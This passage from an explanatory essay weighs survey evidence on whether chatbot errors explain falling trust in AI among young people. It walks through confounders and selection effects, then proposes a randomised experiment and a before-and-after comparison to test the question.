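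Younger adults still use chatbots, though. Pew found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older adults. The BBC found that almost half of people under 35 trusted AI summaries to be accurate. That finding comes from another country and an earlier year, but it suggests that young people can believe AI answers while disliking AI's effects.

Young Americans' fear for their jobs is a more obvious explanation for the change in attitude than AI's wrong answers. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting it to create more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The wider change in attitude coincided with this growing fear, but Gallup did not establish that the fear caused it.

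Environmental concerns may also matter. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and the most common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Those figures cover adults of all ages and are about data centres, not chatbots' answers. Some young people also object to AI-made art or worry about AI's effect on their education. If a teenager already dislikes AI for any of these reasons, a false answer about an anime series may only confirm that opinion.

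Survey answers from people learning to program better support ferguess_k's view. In the Stack Overflow surveys, the share of students with moderate or high trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell from 49.1% in 2024 to 37.4% in 2025. The share worried that AI would take their jobs stayed at 15.0%, so growing fear of job loss can't explain the fall. Stack Overflow attributes the students' less favorable attitude to wrong, incomplete or confusing output. It did not test that explanation, and the new neutral option may account for part of the change, but it is plausible that bad output contributed.

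The students who lost confidence because of errors would have been the most likely to give up AI, but the group's use rose from 63.0% to 73.3%.

The Gallup and Pew surveys covered only adults, so they also leave out most of the people ferguess_k wanted to influence. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about anime every day may react to errors very differently from a 25-year-old looking for work.

### Why a fall in trust does not prove that errors caused it

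Trust in AI may fall because people are losing trust in many sources of information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal government information about health care had fallen from 26% to 16%. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, trust in news fell in 29 of 48 markets. Overall trust in news was 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. A survey that asks only about AI can't separate a reaction to chatbots' mistakes from this general decline.

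Distrust can also cause people to find errors, because somebody who doubts a chatbot will check its answers more often and discover mistakes that a trusting user misses. People who had seen many errors would then report low trust in a survey, even if the errors had not changed anyone's opinion.

In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily users almost certainly encounter more errors than people who rarely use AI, but this does not mean that errors make them like it more, because people who dislike AI tend not to become daily users.

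Average trust among users can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 use AI, and 24 of them, or 60%, trust it. The next year, another 40 people in the group start using it, and 12 of them trust it. Now 36 of the 80 users, or 45%, trust it. Trust among users has dropped 15 percentage points only because the new users were warier from the start. Rapid growth in use makes this a serious possibility in any survey that questions different people each year.

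### An experiment on errors and trust

A randomised experiment could avoid these problems and also test the Gell-Mann amnesia conjecture. Researchers could recruit fans of one anime series, with parents' consent for those under 18, and give them a chatbot to use for a month. A random half would get a version that answered about 35% of questions on the series incorrectly. The other half would get accurate answers about the series, and both versions would behave identically on every other subject. At the end, the researchers would tell participants which answers had been false.

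Before and after the month, the researchers would ask all participants how much they trusted the chatbot on the series, other entertainment and chemistry, and how much they trusted AI in general. They would also measure reliance much as Logg and colleagues did, by letting participants revise their answers to chemistry questions after seeing the chatbot's advice. Afterwards they could count how many people kept using the chatbot and how many switched to another one, to separate the loss to one developer from the loss to AI as a whole.

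A third group could use the accurate version but read news reports about the errors. Far more people saw the advice to put glue on pizza in news reports than received it as an answer to their own question.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, the number of people in each group should be roughly

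*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

Here *p* is the share who would follow the chatbot's chemistry advice without the errors, and *d* is the change the researchers want to detect. If *p* is 40% and the errors reduce it by three percentage points, each group needs about 16 × 0.4 × 0.6/0.03² ≈ 4,300 people. If the errors have that effect only on the third of participants who notice them, the average change is one point, and each group needs about 38,000. A poll the size of Pew's would be too small to detect that change.

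A cheaper option is to study an accident. Suppose false guides to one game spread widely while a similar game escapes, and researchers already have survey answers from players of both. They can then estimate the effect of the errors as

(change in trust among players of the affected game) − (change among players of the other).

If trust fell from 50% to 44% in the first group and from 51% to 49% in the second, the estimate would be −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as news about jobs. The estimate is correct only if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

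In 2024, Google made AI Overviews generally available in the United States before most other countries, so researchers with surveys from before and after the launch could have compared Americans with, for example, Canadians. But Canadians also read about the answers about glue and rocks, so the comparison would have measured only the extra effect on Americans of having the feature in their search results.
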